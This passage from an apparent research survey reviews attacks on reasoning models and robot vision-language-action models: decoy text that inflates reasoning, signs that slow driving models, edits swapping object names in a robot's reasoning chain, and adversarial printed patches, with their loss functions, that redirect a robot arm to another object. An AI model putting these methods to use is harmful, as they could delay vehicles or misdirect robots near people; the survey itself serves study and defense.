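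Decoys also worked on models other than the one they were optimized for, though the size of the effect varied. A decoy optimized on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by a factor of 12, slightly more than one optimized on DeepSeek-R1 itself. A decoy optimized on o1-mini lengthened o1's reasoning by a factor of only 2.9. Newer models have not become more resistant. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

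### The same prompts in a road scene

Han and colleagues tested text from OverThink on three open vision-language models, Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma3. They drew the text onto photographs of roads as if it were a sign, then asked each model for a one-sentence decision about what the vehicle should do. The attacker could change only what the camera saw, not the typed prompt.

Han and colleagues used four sample prompts from OverThink and four from ThinkTrap, another attack on text models. ThinkTrap makes text models use 50 to 100 times as many tokens as a standard request, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Han and colleagues also wrote their own attack text, which they optimized for road scenes by testing candidates on Gemma3. The table gives the average response time over a set of 100 images, as a multiple of the time for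 the unaltered images.

| Text added to the picture | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Four ThinkTrap prompts | 0.94–0.97 | 1.02–1.03 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Four OverThink prompts | 0.95–1.05 | 1.02–1.12 | 2.42–3.84 |
| General request to reason step by step | 1.32 | 1.36 | 3.52 |
| Best road-scene text before optimization | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
| Optimized road-scene text | 4.54 | 3.52 | 16.75 |

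The ThinkTrap prompts had almost no effect on any of the models. OverThink's prompts had little effect on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, and a general request to reason carefully delayed both models more than any of those prompts did. The optimized text slowed all three models. In the example above, the text described a situation that did not match the picture, and the model repeatedly identified the mismatch, corrected itself and started again.

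The multiples in the last row probably overstate the typical effect. When Han and colleagues tested their four best texts on a larger set of 3,000 scenes, the average slowdown was 1.15–2.24 times for Kimi-VL, 1.81–3.11 for Qwen3-VL and 2.25–6.96 for Gemma3. The text that had slowed Kimi-VL 4.54 times on the small set slowed it 2.24 times on the large one. They did not run the OverThink and ThinkTrap prompts on the large set.

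Averages also don't show the worst cases, which matter most for safety. In the worst 5% of cases, the attack added at least 29.5 seconds for Kimi-VL, 36.7 for Gemma3 and 69.5 for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL had a smaller average slowdown than Gemma3 but much longer worst-case delays.

The optimized text also worked when printed. Han and colleagues put it on a sheet of A3 paper about two meters from a camera mounted on a small robotic vehicle. Response times rose by a factor of 4.74 for Kimi-VL, 2.06 for Qwen3-VL and 2.03 for Gemma3. The test used a static office scene, with three measurements per model. It checked whether the camera could pick up the text and did not examine how a moving vehicle would behave.

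### Why the borrowed prompts may have failed

Han and colleagues conclude that prompts that work well on text models don't necessarily work when placed in an image. This describes the result fairly, but several things changed at once, so the cause of the failure remains unclear.

One difference is that OverThink's decoys normally arrive as typed text, in a document the model has to read to answer the question. In the road scenes, the model had to make out the words in a picture and then treat them as a task instead of as part of the scenery. The optimized text also worked from an image, so images don't block every attack of this kind. They could still block these particular prompts, for instance if a decoy full of numbers is harder to read from a picture than ordinary sentences are.

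Kumar and colleagues' image attack was also much weaker than their text attack. It increased reasoning by 2.2 times on GPT-5, 1.5 times on Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.7 times on Kimi K2.6. But they replaced their usual decoys with distracting visual details and unusual art styles, and used only fifteen altered images, so this comparison also doesn't show whether the attack was weaker because it used images.

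The task also changed, and a decoy that claims to be essential to answering a user's question about a document makes less sense when the question is what the car should do next. The three models were not among the nine in OverThink's main test, so they might have resisted the same decoys as typed text. Typing the eight prompts into the same models, with the same pictures and driving question, would have been a simple control. If the responses had then become much longer, the likely reason they had not done so before would be that the prompts were in the image.

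The experiment falls between unchanged and adapted transfer because it kept the attack's wording but changed how the text reached the model. It is good evidence that an attacker can't just print a chatbot attack on a sign and expect it to work, but weaker evidence about a robot that receives the same text through its instruction or a retrieved document.

Gemma3 looks like the exception, since OverThink's prompts slowed it by a factor of 2.42 to 3.84. But the general request to reason step by step slowed it by a factor of 3.52, so the decoys may have only prompted a longer answer. The Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL versions tested were "thinking" models, which reason before answering anyway. Gemma3's normal answer was probably much shorter, so the same amount of added text would increase its response time by a larger factor.

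The same caution applies to the 16.75 for the optimized text, and there is a further limit. Han and colleagues optimized the text on Gemma3, the same model that gave this result, so it shows that the attack works on new pictures but not that it transfers to a new model. The results for Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL do show transfer between models.

None of the three is a VLA model. They wrote driving decisions as text, and no vehicle acted on them. A model that reasons in free text can write 700 tokens about a sign, but many reasoning VLAs can't because they generate boxes or path points instead.

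### Slowing a model that plans a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a closer test because they are reasoning VLAs. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tried to lengthen the models' explanations by corrupting the typed prompt with misspellings, scrambled words and changes of capitalization, rather than by using decoy problems. They point out that existing reasoning attacks are hard to apply unchanged because prompts don't directly control a VLA's reasoning.

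With up to 100 attempts per scene, the corrupted text at least doubled the length of the reasoning in 24.8% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 10.2% for Alpamayo 1.5. Some of this may be chance, because Alpamayo samples its reasoning with some randomness and an unusually long explanation is more likely to turn up in 100 attempts than in one.

A second test is harder to explain that way. The researchers ran both models in a driving simulator, made only one random corruption per decision, and subtracted the variation seen without an attack. They counted an attack as successful if the reasoning was on average more than 25% longer over at least four decisions in a row. This happened in 8% of 50 driving clips for Alpamayo 1 and in 20% for Alpamayo 1.5. So text can prolong the reasoning of a real reasoning VLA, but the effect is much smaller and less reliable than in chatbots.

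Teymoorianfard and colleagues didn't test a decoy problem, which might work better than misspellings or might do nothing. A decoy only works if the model tries to solve it, and in a separate test Alpamayo 1 largely ignored malicious instructions that were spelled correctly.

An attacker who can tamper with the model itself can also plant a backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe one in driving models that write out their plans, where a particular pattern of reflections in the camera image triggers an abnormally long response. This attack doesn't depend on the model reading or obeying any text.

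### Token limits and fixed chains

Developers usually cap the number of tokens a model may generate, and the cap also limits the delay. If the cap is *N* tokens and the model normally generates *n*, the largest possible slowdown is

$$\frac{T_0 + N/v}{T_0 + n/v}$$

Gu and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that reach the cap. The reported multiple then depends largely on how far the developer set the cap above the normal length, so it is a weaker measure of the attack. This may have inflated the result for Gemma3, which reached its cap when Han and colleagues validated one of their texts.

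In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured Alpamayo 1 generating 10.12 tokens per second on a powerful desktop machine, where a whole decision took about 4 seconds. The explanation normally had 11 to 20 tokens, but the default cap was 256. Doubling an explanation from 20 to 40 tokens would add about 2 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels 27 meters. An attack that reached the cap would add 23 seconds, making the whole decision take about seven times as long.

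Lowering the cap to 40 tokens would limit the extra delay to 2 seconds. Jeon and colleagues kept the default because a tighter limit might harm the model's reasoning, although they had never seen it use more than 20 tokens. When the robot reaches the cap, it could act on an unfinished explanation, or switch to a smaller and faster model, as Han and colleagues suggest. Both are better than waiting, but an attacker could then use a sign to choose when the robot loses its best model.

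In principle, fixed-form chains offer stronger protection. MolmoAct's chain has a nearly fixed length, so a decoy can't add much if the model keeps to the format. ECoT is more exposed because it reasons in words and lists the objects in view. An attacker might lengthen that list just by cluttering the table, though nobody in these studies tried it.

In some designs, reasoning adds almost no delay. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) compares three models with the same backbone. A decision took 76.2 milliseconds without reasoning, 3,178.5 milliseconds with token-by-token reasoning, and 83.2 milliseconds with all the reasoning done in parallel. The parallel version has no sequence of tokens for an attacker to prolong.

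TacitVLA gets a similar benefit by writing its notes while the arm is moving. In the counting tasks described earlier, an attacker would have to slow the writing of each note more than eightfold before the arm had to wait.

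## Editing the robot's reasoning text directly

Yin and colleagues lowered DeepThinkVLA's success rate by filling its reasoning chain with random text. A fluent but false chain better tests what an attacker could do. Trinh, Ansari and colleagues (2026) ran that test on the same model in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They changed only which objects the reasoning text mentioned and left the camera image unchanged.

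DeepThinkVLA suits this experiment because it finishes writing its reasoning, in plain English, before it computes any movement. A program can pause the model there, edit the text and let the model continue.

### The entity swap and its four conditions

The edit is an entity swap. A program searches a text for 29 object names from LIBERO and replaces each one it finds with a different, randomly chosen name from the list. It uses the same replacement wherever the name recurs in that text and leaves every other word alone. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", and in the apple example "Move to the apple" might become "Move to the knife". The edited sentence still reads normally but names the wrong object.

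Trinh and colleagues could use the same swap to corrupt a one-sentence instruction, a paragraph of reasoning, or both. They ran 600 simulated episodes in each of four conditions, using the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal.

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.3% |
| Clean | Names swapped before the action step | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
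| Names swapped | The chain the model writes for the clean instruction | 59.3% |

DeepThinkVLA writes a new chain every ten time steps, so the program had to intervene each time. In the last condition, the program had the model write a chain from the clean instruction and the current camera image, then passed that chain to the action step with the swapped instruction. The chain was up to date and written by the model, but it contradicted the swapped instruction.

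Swapping the names in the chain alone cost 20.8 points, even though the robot had the correct instruction throughout. The last two rows of the table make a more careful comparison, because the instruction was equally wrong in both and the episodes began from the same starting positions. The swapped instruction cost 85.8 points when the model reasoned from it, and supplying the correct chain recovered 47.8 of those points:

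$$\frac{59.3 - 11.5}{97.3 - 11.5} = \frac{47.8}{85.8} \approx 56\%$$

Success rose on all ten tasks. If the chain had made no difference, the chance of that would have been 1 in 1,024. Trinh and colleagues committed to this comparison before they ran the last condition, so they could not have picked it for its result.

The recovery after supplying the correct chain is strong evidence of coupling between the chain and the robot's actions. The same image fits all ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, so once the instruction was wrong, the model could tell what the user wanted only from the chain.

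### A prediction that failed

Trinh and colleagues expected a larger recovery because they hypothesized that the robot uses the reasoning chain, not the instruction, to determine which object to act on. They predicted in advance that a correct chain would leave the robot's success rate only 5 to 15 points below normal. It was 38.0 points below, and they report the prediction as falsified.

Several effects could account for those 38 points. The instruction is a direct input to the action step, so a wrong one can misdirect the arm whatever the chain contains. Two contradictory texts might also disrupt the model more than either would alone. Some of the swapped instructions are also strange, which can lower success without misdirecting the arm. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026), adding two irrelevant words to ordinary instructions lowered one small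 VLA model's success by 76 points. Trinh and colleagues suggest separating these effects by replacing a name in the instruction with a synonym, which would change the wording without contradicting the chain.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table below gives success rates for four of the ten.

| Task | Both clean | Chain swapped | Instruction swapped | Instruction swapped, clean chain |
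|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on the stove | 100.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% |
| Moving the cream cheese into the bowl | 98.3% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% |
| Placing the bowl on the cabinet | 96.7% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Moving the wine bottle to the rack | 91.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

On the stove task, a correct chain was almost enough by itself. On the task with the wine bottle and the rack, a false chain lowered the score by 38 points, but a correct one recovered only 10. On the task with the bowl and the cabinet, a false chain did no harm. The coupling between reasoning and action therefore seems to vary by task within a single model, so an attacker who knows that DeepThinkVLA depends on its chain on average still doesn't know which tasks are vulnerable.

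Some of this variation is probably accidental. The researchers used only three swapped instructions per task, for 20 episodes each, so one odd swap could account for a third of a task's result. The list also includes near-duplicates such as "bowl" and "black bowl", and a swap that barely changed the meaning may be one reason the robot still put the bowl on the plate in 48.3% of episodes with a swapped instruction.

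A wrong instruction with a correct chain lowered performance by 38.0 points, and a wrong chain with a correct instruction lowered it by 20.8. These results are safer to read as a comparison of two procedures than as a ranking of the two texts, because the chain condition used a new random swap for each episode, while the instruction condition kept the same swap for a whole run of 20. The October 2026 version of the paper keeps the numbers and treats them this way. The earlier version concluded that the instruction was the primary way the robot identifies its target, although it included no significance test because ten tasks gave too little statistical power.

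Another reason to think the chain condition understates what a deliberate attacker could do is that the false target could change partway through an episode. The program redrew its replacements whenever the model wrote a new chain, and a name kept its replacement only as long as the chain mentioned the same objects in the same order. An attacker who wanted the robot to target the knife would instead write "knife" every time.

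### What language contributes in each LIBERO suite

Before this experiment, Trinh and colleagues had swapped names in the chain on all four of LIBERO's ten-task suites, using an earlier set-up of the simulation software. The swap lowered the score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long (a suite of longer tasks, most with several parts) and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. The drops probably differ because the robot can work out more from the picture in some suites than in others.

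*LangForce* (2026) offers a simple way to measure this, with a version of a standard VLA model that acted on the image alone, without language. The table compares that model's success rates with how much performance DeepThinkVLA loses when its reasoning chain is swapped.

| Suite | What the instruction has to supply | Success without language | Cost of a swapped chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Which of ten tasks to do in a single scene | 9.8% | 19.3 points |
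| LIBERO-Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 90.2% | 6.2 points |
| LIBERO-Long | Very little, because eight of the nine scenes have only one task | 86.0% | 4.7 points |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object goes in the basket | 99.6% | 3.2 points |

A robot that guessed among the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks would be right about 10% of the time, almost exactly the success rate of the model without language. On LIBERO-Object, the instruction names the object to fetch, but each scene has only one task, so a model can learn to identify the object from the scene. On LIBERO-Spatial, the instruction specifies which bowl to move, but each task has its own starting arrangement, so a model can learn to identify the bowl from that arrangement.

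Other studies found the same order with different methods. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports results for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, with unreadable instructions. A single model trained on all four suites succeeded 10% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, 82–86% on LIBERO-Spatial and 100% on LIBERO-Object. In *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), translating the instructions into nine other languages cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.9% to between 6% and 15%. On LIBERO-Object, success was at least 73% in every language and hardly fell in Spanish and French.

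*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which introduced the harder version of the benchmark, reports that blank instructions seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on LIBERO-Long. That would mean the model did fairly well on LIBERO-Goal without being told which of the ten tasks to do, which is hard to believe given the later results.

The small drops in performance outside LIBERO-Goal are poor evidence that a robot is safe, because in most of those scenes the robot has only one job and can do it while ignoring the reasoning text. A kitchen is much more like LIBERO-Goal, since a person might want any of a dozen things from the same counter.

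### Plain name swaps and more sophisticated text

The entity swap was one of seven corruptions that Trinh and colleagues tried on the chain across the forty tasks. Five others reordered the sentences, reversed direction words, replaced words with random tokens, replaced words with random tokens at gradually increasing rates, or padded the chain with irrelevant text. For the seventh, they used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, to rewrite the chain as a plausible but wrong plan.

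In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare six corruptions side by side, leaving out the gradual one. The plain name swap did the most harm, more than the plans that a language model had written to mislead. They summarize the pattern by saying that the action decoder responds to object references but not to the order of the steps, to spatial terms or to whether the individual words make sense.

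This is quite different from text models, where a wrong answer does more harm when a persuasive justification comes with it. DeepThinkVLA's action decoder seems to respond more to the things named in the chain than to the reasoning about them, so an attacker would gain little from persuasive writing and a lot from changing one noun. But Llama 3.1 wrote its plans without seeing how the robot reacted to them. A current model that learned from the robot's behavior, as the attacking model in SABER does, might find more damaging text.

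The result for random tokens is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Trinh and colleagues found that random tokens did less damage than the name swap, but in Yin and colleagues' tests, random content cut DeepThinkVLA's success on LIBERO-Goal by almost 37 points, about twice as much as the swap did. The two teams may have randomized different amounts of the text, and nobody has compared the two versions directly.

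### Did the robot go for the wrong object?

The success rates show only that the robot stopped doing what the user had asked. Trinh and colleagues counted an episode as a failure whether the arm picked up the object named in the false reasoning chain, reached for something else or froze, so the attack success rate as *TRAP* defines it is unknown.

The best evidence on this point comes from five episodes that the researchers rendered as video. The robot was told to turn on the stove, and only its reasoning text was false. In three episodes, the swap had replaced "stove" with "basket", "moka pot" or "milk", none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the replacement was cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for the cream cheese. In one of those two episodes, it never touched the stove's knob.

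Five episodes of one task prove very little, but they suggest that a false reasoning chain redirects the robot when the object it names is in view and does nothing otherwise. Most of the names on the list refer to objects that aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene. If the pattern holds, the 20.8-point drop averages many harmless swaps with a few very effective ones, and an attacker who named only objects on the table would do considerably better. Trinh and colleagues did not split their results by whether the named object was in view.

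Scoring the false goal as well as the real one would settle the matter. Ide and colleagues did this for instructions by giving models the instruction for a different LIBERO-Goal task, so the false goal was always possible in the scene, and recording which of the two tasks the robot completed. Irrelevant words easily disrupted two small models, but both still carried out the other task when given its instruction. The same procedure would work for DeepThinkVLA's chain, and it would resemble the experiment in which *TRAP* paired chains with mismatched instructions on three other models.

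Another uncertainty is that, in the two conditions with an edited or supplied chain, the program passed the text to the action decoder through a separate pathway that doesn't reproduce normal generation exactly. When Trinh and colleagues reinserted a chain the model had just written, no value in the resulting movement changed by more than 0.024. But they checked only one moment in one episode, and small differences could add up over a whole task. If insertion does some harm by itself, the experiment overstates the damage from a false chain and understates how much a correct chain can repair.

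### A robot that writes its plan once

CoTinyVLA (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller model that also depends on what it has written. Its reasoning has two parts. At the start of an episode, the model writes a plan as an ordered list of subgoals. Then, before every eight time steps of movement, it writes a short note on the current step, the state of the gripper and the next small action.

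They replaced the plan while the robot was working and kept the instruction correct. Each figure comes from 20 episodes.

| Plan | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 100% | 100% |
| Empty | 80% | 40% |
| Written for a different task | 75% | 35% |

The damage was again greater on LIBERO-Goal. Lee and colleagues explain this differently, saying that LIBERO-Goal tasks consist of subgoals whose order the plan sets out. Both explanations may be right, though several of the tasks, such as turning on the stove, have hardly any steps to put in order.

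Over both suites, the robot failed only 2 more episodes out of 40 with the false plan than with the empty one. Most of the loss therefore came from taking away the correct plan, and there is little sign that the false plan drew the robot toward another task. The scoring covered only the original task, so it could not have shown this directly. CoTinyVLA seems to need its plan, unlike DeepThinkVLA, which performed almost as well when Yin and colleagues hid its chain. However, a chain can still mislead DeepThinkVLA.

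Removing all of CoTinyVLA's reasoning lowered success to zero. But the removal also changed the position in the text from which the action decoder reads, so the failure may have had nothing to do with what the reasoning contained.

CoTinyVLA might be easier to tamper with than DeepThinkVLA. It can keep one plan for a whole episode, so an edit at the start would last until the end, whereas an edit to DeepThinkVLA's chain lasts for only ten time steps. The tampering might also be easier to notice. When the plan was empty, the step number in CoTinyVLA's notes moved backward in 13.0% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 0.8% normally. A monitoring program could check for these backward moves.

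### Corrections that changed the text but not the movement

Karnik and colleagues tried to correct a robot's reasoning instead of attacking it. They trained a separate model to predict, while the robot is still writing, whether its reasoning will be correct, and to steer the wording when an error seems likely. In DeepThinkVLA, this raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of statements about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the robot's success rate over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus hardly changed. In one example, the robot wrongly wrote that the cream cheese was in the gripper, and correcting the mistake made little difference to the movement that followed.

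Differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the entity-swap result, even though both teams tested DeepThinkVLA. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so it already identified the target and a better chain had little to add. They also pooled all four suites, and in three of them the picture largely determines the task. Together, the two studies suggest that the chain influences which object DeepThinkVLA goes for much more than how it handles the object. False statements about the gripper's state might then be as ineffective as true ones, though nobody has tested that.

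The same method did change a driving model's behavior. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, it raised the share of correct explanations from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell by 30.4% on a set of difficult clips. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow arrow for its left turn, but the model's explanation cited the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted an explanation that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the model planned a path that slowed the car. This shows that reasoning text affects actions in a second kind of robot. A false explanation could presumably make the car keep going at a yellow arrow, although the researchers only tested corrections.

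### Write access and the comparison with text models

All of these experiments were run in simulation and assumed that an attacker can edit the robot's reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues argue that someone who controlled the software running the model could do this, but they did not test how an attacker would get that control. Such an attacker could probably also change the instruction, which did far more damage, or send false commands to the motors. Editing the reasoning text would mainly appeal to an attacker when other defenses are in place. As Trinh and colleagues point out, filters and confirmation prompts usually check the user's instruction. They don't usually check what the robot writes afterwards.

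Developers may also provide edit access to the reasoning text, since one argument for reasoning in words is that a person can read the robot's plan and correct it. The recovery of 47.8 points suggests that such corrections can work, at least when the reasoning is wrong about the object. But anyone else who reaches the same interface can use it to mislead the robot.

There is fairly good evidence that text models and robots that reason before acting share a weakness. DeepThinkVLA rarely failed because of a false name when the picture determined the task, but failed much more often when the picture didn't. In the closest text-model experiment, by Jia and Mu, Gemma-2 9B rarely followed a false step on easy arithmetic but often did on hard problems. The percentages aren't comparable, but in both cases a corrupted chain did the most harm when the model had little else to go on.

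These experiments don't test prompt attacks. A prompt attack has to make the model write something false, and the researchers skipped that step by writing the false text into the chain themselves. A Preemptive Answer attack, for example, has to do this with a line placed before the reasoning begins. The condition with a swapped instruction doesn't test this step either, because a robot that receives an instruction about cream cheese, reasons about cream cheese and goes for the cream cheese is following its instruction, and its reasoning hasn't failed.

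The fourth condition suggests how to run the missing test. An experimenter could add a text attack to the instruction, record the robot's chain, and then repeat the episode with the same attack but substitute the chain the robot would have written without it. If the robot recovered, the attack had worked by changing the chain. If it still failed, the attack text had probably affected the robot's movements directly.

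## Changing the reasoning through the camera

An attacker who can't edit a robot's instruction or its reasoning text may still be able to put something in front of its camera. Huang, Zhu and colleagues did this with adversarial patches, first in simulation and then as printed patterns on a real table. The user's instruction stays the same and, unlike in the entity-swap experiments, the model generates the false reasoning chain itself.

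### A loss for the chain and a loss for the action

A program computes the patch by adjusting its pixels to reduce a loss, which is a number that shows how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants. This requires white-box access. The attacker looks for the patch that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chain}}(\tilde{O}, I, R^*) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(\tilde{O}, R^*, I, a^*)$$

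on average over many recorded images. Here *Õ* is the camera image with the patch in it, *I* is the user's real instruction, and *R*\* and *a*\* are the chain and the action that the attacker wants. The factor λ sets how much weight the action gets.

The chain loss adds up a penalty for each token of the target chain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chain}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t}, \tilde{O}, I)$$

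In the apple example, the box around the knife has its left edge at 160. The token "160" adds 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1%, but only 0.1 if the patch raises that probability to 90%. A patch with a low total loss makes the model likely to draw its box around the knife, even though the instruction is still "pick up the apple".

The action loss measures how far the robot's movement is from the one the attacker wants. It is calculated as if the model had already generated the target chain, so it covers the step from chain to movement. The patch can also influence the movement directly, because the action step receives the image too.

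### Which loss redirects the robot

Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested each of their three models on five pairs of tasks. For each pair, they computed one patch from 25 arrangements of the objects and also tried it on ten new arrangements. The SimplerEnv scenes, used for MolmoAct and InstructVLA, contained at least one extra object to guard against patches that simply made the robot grab something other than what the user wanted.

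| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97% | 3.39% | 0.32% |
| Action loss only | 9.68% | 6.77% | 0.00% |
| Chain loss only | 49.52% | 4.03% | 69.04% |
| Both losses | 48.06% | 33.71% | 75.84% |
| Both losses, new arrangements | 48.00% | 31.60% | 75.20% |

The action-only patch represents a standard kind of attack on VLA models, which ignores the reasoning. It hardly ever redirected a robot. For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, attacking the reasoning chain worked far better than attacking the movement. One likely reason is that a task takes many different movements, and a fixed patch would have to produce the right one each time, while the box or path points to the same object throughout.

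The attack's success rate on MolmoAct is close to the model's normal success rate of 50.40% on the ten tasks from which these five pairs came. Once the patch had corrupted the path, the robot seems to have done the attacker's task about as reliably as it normally does these ten.

### Why InstructVLA resisted the chain-only patch

InstructVLA's results are puzzling. When Huang, Zhu and colleagues shuffled chains and instructions so that they conflicted, InstructVLA and MolmoAct gave almost the same results. But the chain-only patch redirected MolmoAct in about half of the trials and InstructVLA in 4.03%, barely more than random noise did.

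The patch got InstructVLA to write the attacker's subtask, but the arm then tended to repeat a single pattern of movement, and the model's internal representations were far from those produced by ordinary images. Adding the action loss kept the representations closer to normal and raised attack success to 33.71%. Huang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a chain-only patch is enough when a corrupted chain reliably reaches the action decoder, but that the action loss is necessary when this coupling is weak or unstable.

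Weak coupling can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have shown up in the shuffling experiment, where InstructVLA did the chain's task slightly more often than MolmoAct. The main difference between the two experiments is that the action step received a clean image in the shuffling experiment and an image with a patch in it during the attack. With the patch in view, MolmoAct carried out a false chain almost four times as often, and InstructVLA only a quarter as often. The comparison is rough, since the attack used only half of the tasks, but it suggests that the patch also affected the action step directly. This seems to have helped the attacker with MolmoAct but stopped InstructVLA from working properly.

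Two other findings fit this explanation. While MolmoAct was generating its chain, the patch shifted the model's attention from the orange the user had asked for to the can of Coke the attacker wanted, so the patch changed how the model processed the scene. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that changes to the camera image can alter the actions of InstructVLA and Alpamayo without changing a word of their written reasoning.

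A direct test would keep the patch in view but give the action step the chain that the model writes when the patch is absent. This would follow the design of Trinh and colleagues' experiment, which paired a swapped instruction with a correct chain.

The size of the patch also mattered. With a small patch, MolmoAct mostly did the user's task. With a somewhat larger one, the arm hardly moved, and MolmoAct switched to the attacker's task only when the patch was larger still. The middle result resembles the shuffling experiment, where MolmoAct often did neither task.

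### Other wordings, other requests and other models

An attacker usually can't know exactly how a user will phrase a request. Huang, Zhu and colleagues varied the instruction for the task with the highest attack success, picking up an orange. Some versions used different words, such as "grasp the orange", and others added words, such as "please".

| Instruction | MolmoAct | InstructVLA |
|---|---|---|
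| Original | 72.0% | 67.4% |
| Reworded | 70.6% | 25.1% |
| With extra words | 60.0% | 44.8% |

Rewording barely reduced the attack's success on MolmoAct but cut it by more than half on InstructVLA. Huang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructVLA is more sensitive because it reasons in words. But some of the drop may come from VLA models' general sensitivity to wording. Success rates for the same wordings without a patch would show how much.

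A single patch computed to produce the same behavior whatever the user asked for mostly failed when the request involved objects in the scene, with success rates of 0.7% for MolmoAct, 6.0% for GraspVLA and 25.0% for InstructVLA. The rates rose to 35.7%, 21.0% and 65.0% when the request was unrelated to the scene, such as picking up a box when there was none. A false chain of reasoning is probably easier to induce when the instruction doesn't match anything the camera can see. In practice, an attacker would need a good guess about what the user will ask for.

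The patches also lost much of their effect on closely related models. Huang, Zhu and colleagues computed a patch on a version of MolmoAct that had extra training on one set of robot data, then used it on the version without that training. Attack success fell from 48.05% to 18.39%. For InstructVLA, they moved the patch from a version that receives only images and text to one that also receives the robot's joint state, and success fell from 33.10% to 9.20%. Some of the loss may reflect differences in skill, because a less capable robot also completes fewer of the attacker's tasks.

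Even 9.20% is more than random noise achieved, and an attacker might need only one success. But each test stayed within one model family. Huang, Zhu and colleagues leave transfer between differently built VLA models to future work, so their results don't show how a patch made for MolmoAct would affect GraspVLA.

### Printed patches on a real table

The physical trials used GraspVLA on a real robot arm. The user asked for a carrot, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a knife. In one set of 15 trials, the patch lay in the open on the table. It corrupted at least one step of the reasoning in 13 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. With so few trials, the true rate of completing the attacker's task could plausibly be between about 15% and 58%.

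The gap between 13 and 5 shows how much a physical attack depends on continuing to fool the model. GraspVLA reasons again as it moves, so one false box doesn't decide the outcome. Huang, Zhu and colleagues found that the patch became less effective when large arm movements made the camera image very different from the images used to compute it. In several failed trials, the model drew its box around the patch itself, which was an error but not the one the attacker wanted.

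In another set of trials, the pattern served as a tablecloth with objects standing on it. One version succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and a version that looked more like an ordinary printed picture succeeded in 17 of 50, a difference that chance could easily explain. These rates are about half of what GraspVLA's patches achieved in simulation, but still high for printed material that the robot's owner might not find suspicious.

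Covering part of a patch can stop it from working. In simulation, covering the central tenth of the patch cut attack success to 2.8% for MolmoAct, 20.0% for InstructVLA and 0% for GraspVLA. The tablecloth worked with objects on top of it, but it was much larger, and Huang, Zhu and colleagues had designed it for a cluttered table.

### Checking the chain against the instruction

A successful patch leaves the robot with an instruction about one object and a chain about another. Huang, Zhu and colleagues built a detector that checks for this mismatch differently for each kind of chain. For boxes, a separate object detector finds the object the user named, and a program compares its position with the robot's box. For paths, the program checks whether the path agrees with the detected object. For sentences, a small language model compares the meanings of the subtask and the instruction.

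| Chain | Ordinary chains accepted | Attacked chains rejected | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (GraspVLA) | 87.00% | 92.50% | 202 milliseconds |
| Path (MolmoAct) | 77.01% | 87.42% | 114 milliseconds |
| Sentence (InstructVLA) | 86.07% | 91.94% | 3 milliseconds |

The path check catches most of these attacks, but its false alarms are a serious problem. If it wrongly rejected 23% of ordinary chains and each error were independent, a robot that reasoned five times during a task would avoid a false alarm in only 27% of tasks. Errors within one scene are probably related, so the real figure may be higher, but users would get annoyed and turn the check off if it stopped the robot this often.

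The attackers in this test also did not try to avoid detection. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, a similar check on a robot's written reasoning failed against attackers who adapted to it.

### Three models under altered images

*TRAP* compares patches only on models that reason. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* compares two models that reason with one that doesn't, and measures ordinary failure instead of hijacking. OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning step, DeepThinkVLA reasons in text, and RD-VLA refines a hidden numerical state over 12 rounds. The researchers altered the whole camera image, either with random noise or with a white-box attack that changes every pixel slightly. They computed the white-box changes in one step or, for a stronger attack, in ten steps. Each success rate below comes from 600 episodes across four LIBERO suites.

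| Camera image | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Heavy random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
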